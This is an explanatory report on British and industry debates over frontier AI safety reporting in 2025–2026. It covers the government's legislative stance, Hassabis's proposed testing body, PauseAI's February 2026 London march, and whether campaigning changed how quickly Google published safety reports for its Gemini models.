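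The government was struggling that autumn to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. But on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government was considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI, and looking at how to identify and report near misses.

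Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a clause in the same bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The clause could make ministers less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would not in itself give the public a safety report.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that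 Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The institute depends on companies that can refuse to cooperate, so the fear of losing access is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against compulsory testing than against compulsory reporting. A British version of California's reporting rule would require companies to publish little beyond what California already requires. Those reports are available online in Britain, but British ministers cannot enforce the Californian rule.

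### Hassabis proposes a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, published an essay calling for a new approach to testing frontier models. He proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. By September the essay had prompted talks among leaders from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

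This went further than DeepMind's position a year earlier. In August 2025 the company defended its testing of Gemini 2.5 but did not argue that outsiders should examine a model before the public uses it. The body under discussion would carry out such examinations. That would be close to the independent testing before every release that PauseAI at first mistakenly thought Google had promised in Seoul.

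A testing body might not stop a dangerous release, however. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as requiring companies to fix the faults the testers find. Rubio-Licht argued that a company whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it. The proposal also does little to meet the British campaign's narrower request. Unless the body published its results, or at least the dates of its tests, the public would again have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the testing.

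### The march of February 2026

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office. While there, Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer agreed to do the same.

PauseAI's next large London protest was a march on 28 February 2026 past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer reported an estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march. The march was about five times the size of the June 2025 protest, going by Business Insider's estimate of 60 people there.

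Some of the growth came from PauseAI's partners. Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harm done by existing AI products, was a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film. Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, also took part. Many of the marchers Transformer spoke to were worried about data centres, water use or artists' livelihoods, and speakers outside the offices covered subjects from human extinction to the power of technology companies. The range of concerns brought in more people but left less room for a detailed complaint about the date of a model card.

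PauseAI's main demand was that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI, as a step towards binding international regulation. The coalition also wanted the British government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

The accusation against Google had almost disappeared. PauseAI's press release on the march did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Seoul commitments or safety reports. In it, PauseAI accused only the British government of not keeping its promises, saying the government had called AI safety a priority but had not even held a consultation on a new law. PauseAI now presented Hassabis, to whom the parliamentarians had addressed their complaint, as a good example. It noted that he had said he would support a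 pause in principle, and it called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

By then Google had published safety reports on release day for three models in a row, so the old complaint was much weaker. PauseAI had also set aside its larger aim only for the 2025 campaign, and Joseph Miller had warned of the temptation to water down demands.

### Whether the campaign changed Google's conduct

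| Date | Pressure on Google | Google's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to 9 April 2025 | Transformer and Fortune accuse Google of breaking promises | Google promises a report on 2 April |
| 16 to 28 April 2025 | Kevin Bankston calls the first card "meager" | First card, then a fuller one with dangerous-capability results |
| 17 June 2025 | An MP tables a question a week later | Technical report with findings from outside testers |
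| 30 June 2025 | PauseAI's protest | No immediate change |
| 1 August 2025 | EU duties begin the next day | Same-day card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| 29 August 2025 | The parliamentarians' letter | DeepMind names three testers and discloses UK AISI's late access |
| 18 November 2025 | California has enacted SB 53 | Same-day card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro |
| 19 February 2026 | SB 53 is in force | Same-day but thinner card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

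The protest cannot have caused the improvements Google made that spring, because Google published the fuller model card two months before the protest and the technical report 13 days before. Google had also announced in April that it would publish the technical report once the model was generally available.

Press criticism is a more plausible cause of the April documents, but the evidence is weak. Google promised a report only after journalists began asking for one, and it released the dangerous-capability results within two weeks of Bankston's complaint that they were missing. But Google had already written in the first card that those results were "coming soon". The criticism may have led Google to publish sooner without changing what it planned to publish.

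The protest could have influenced the more important change, Google's move to same-day reporting on 1 August. Ministers had also answered two parliamentary questions about Google in July. But the approaching EU duties explain the change at least as well. A company that has to finish a risk assessment before release already has most of the material for a model card. OpenAI and Anthropic had also shown that a developer could publish a safety report with a release, and Google could now work from its June report.

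The law does not fully explain why Google published its results. The EU's rules did not require it to do so on the day of release, and SB 53 was still a bill when Deep Think came out. Google's choice to publish suggests that it cared about its reputation for openness. Journalists, policy specialists, PauseAI and rival developers had all put that reputation under pressure, and Google does not appear to have said which of them, if any, persuaded it.

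The campaign's effect is clearest in what DeepMind disclosed in August, which the public might never have learned without the letter. After TIME questioned DeepMind for an article about the letter, the company named three outside testers and admitted that UK AISI had received the model after its release.

PauseAI cannot take credit for the new laws. A California legislator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, more than two months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and experts spent nine months drafting the EU's safety code before it came out in July. Britain, where the campaign had most influence, has passed no equivalent law.

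Google's biggest change has been to report sooner, which its competitors or the new laws also pushed it to do. It has changed least in publishing the names of outside testers and the dates of their work, which PauseAI had specifically demanded but neither law requires.
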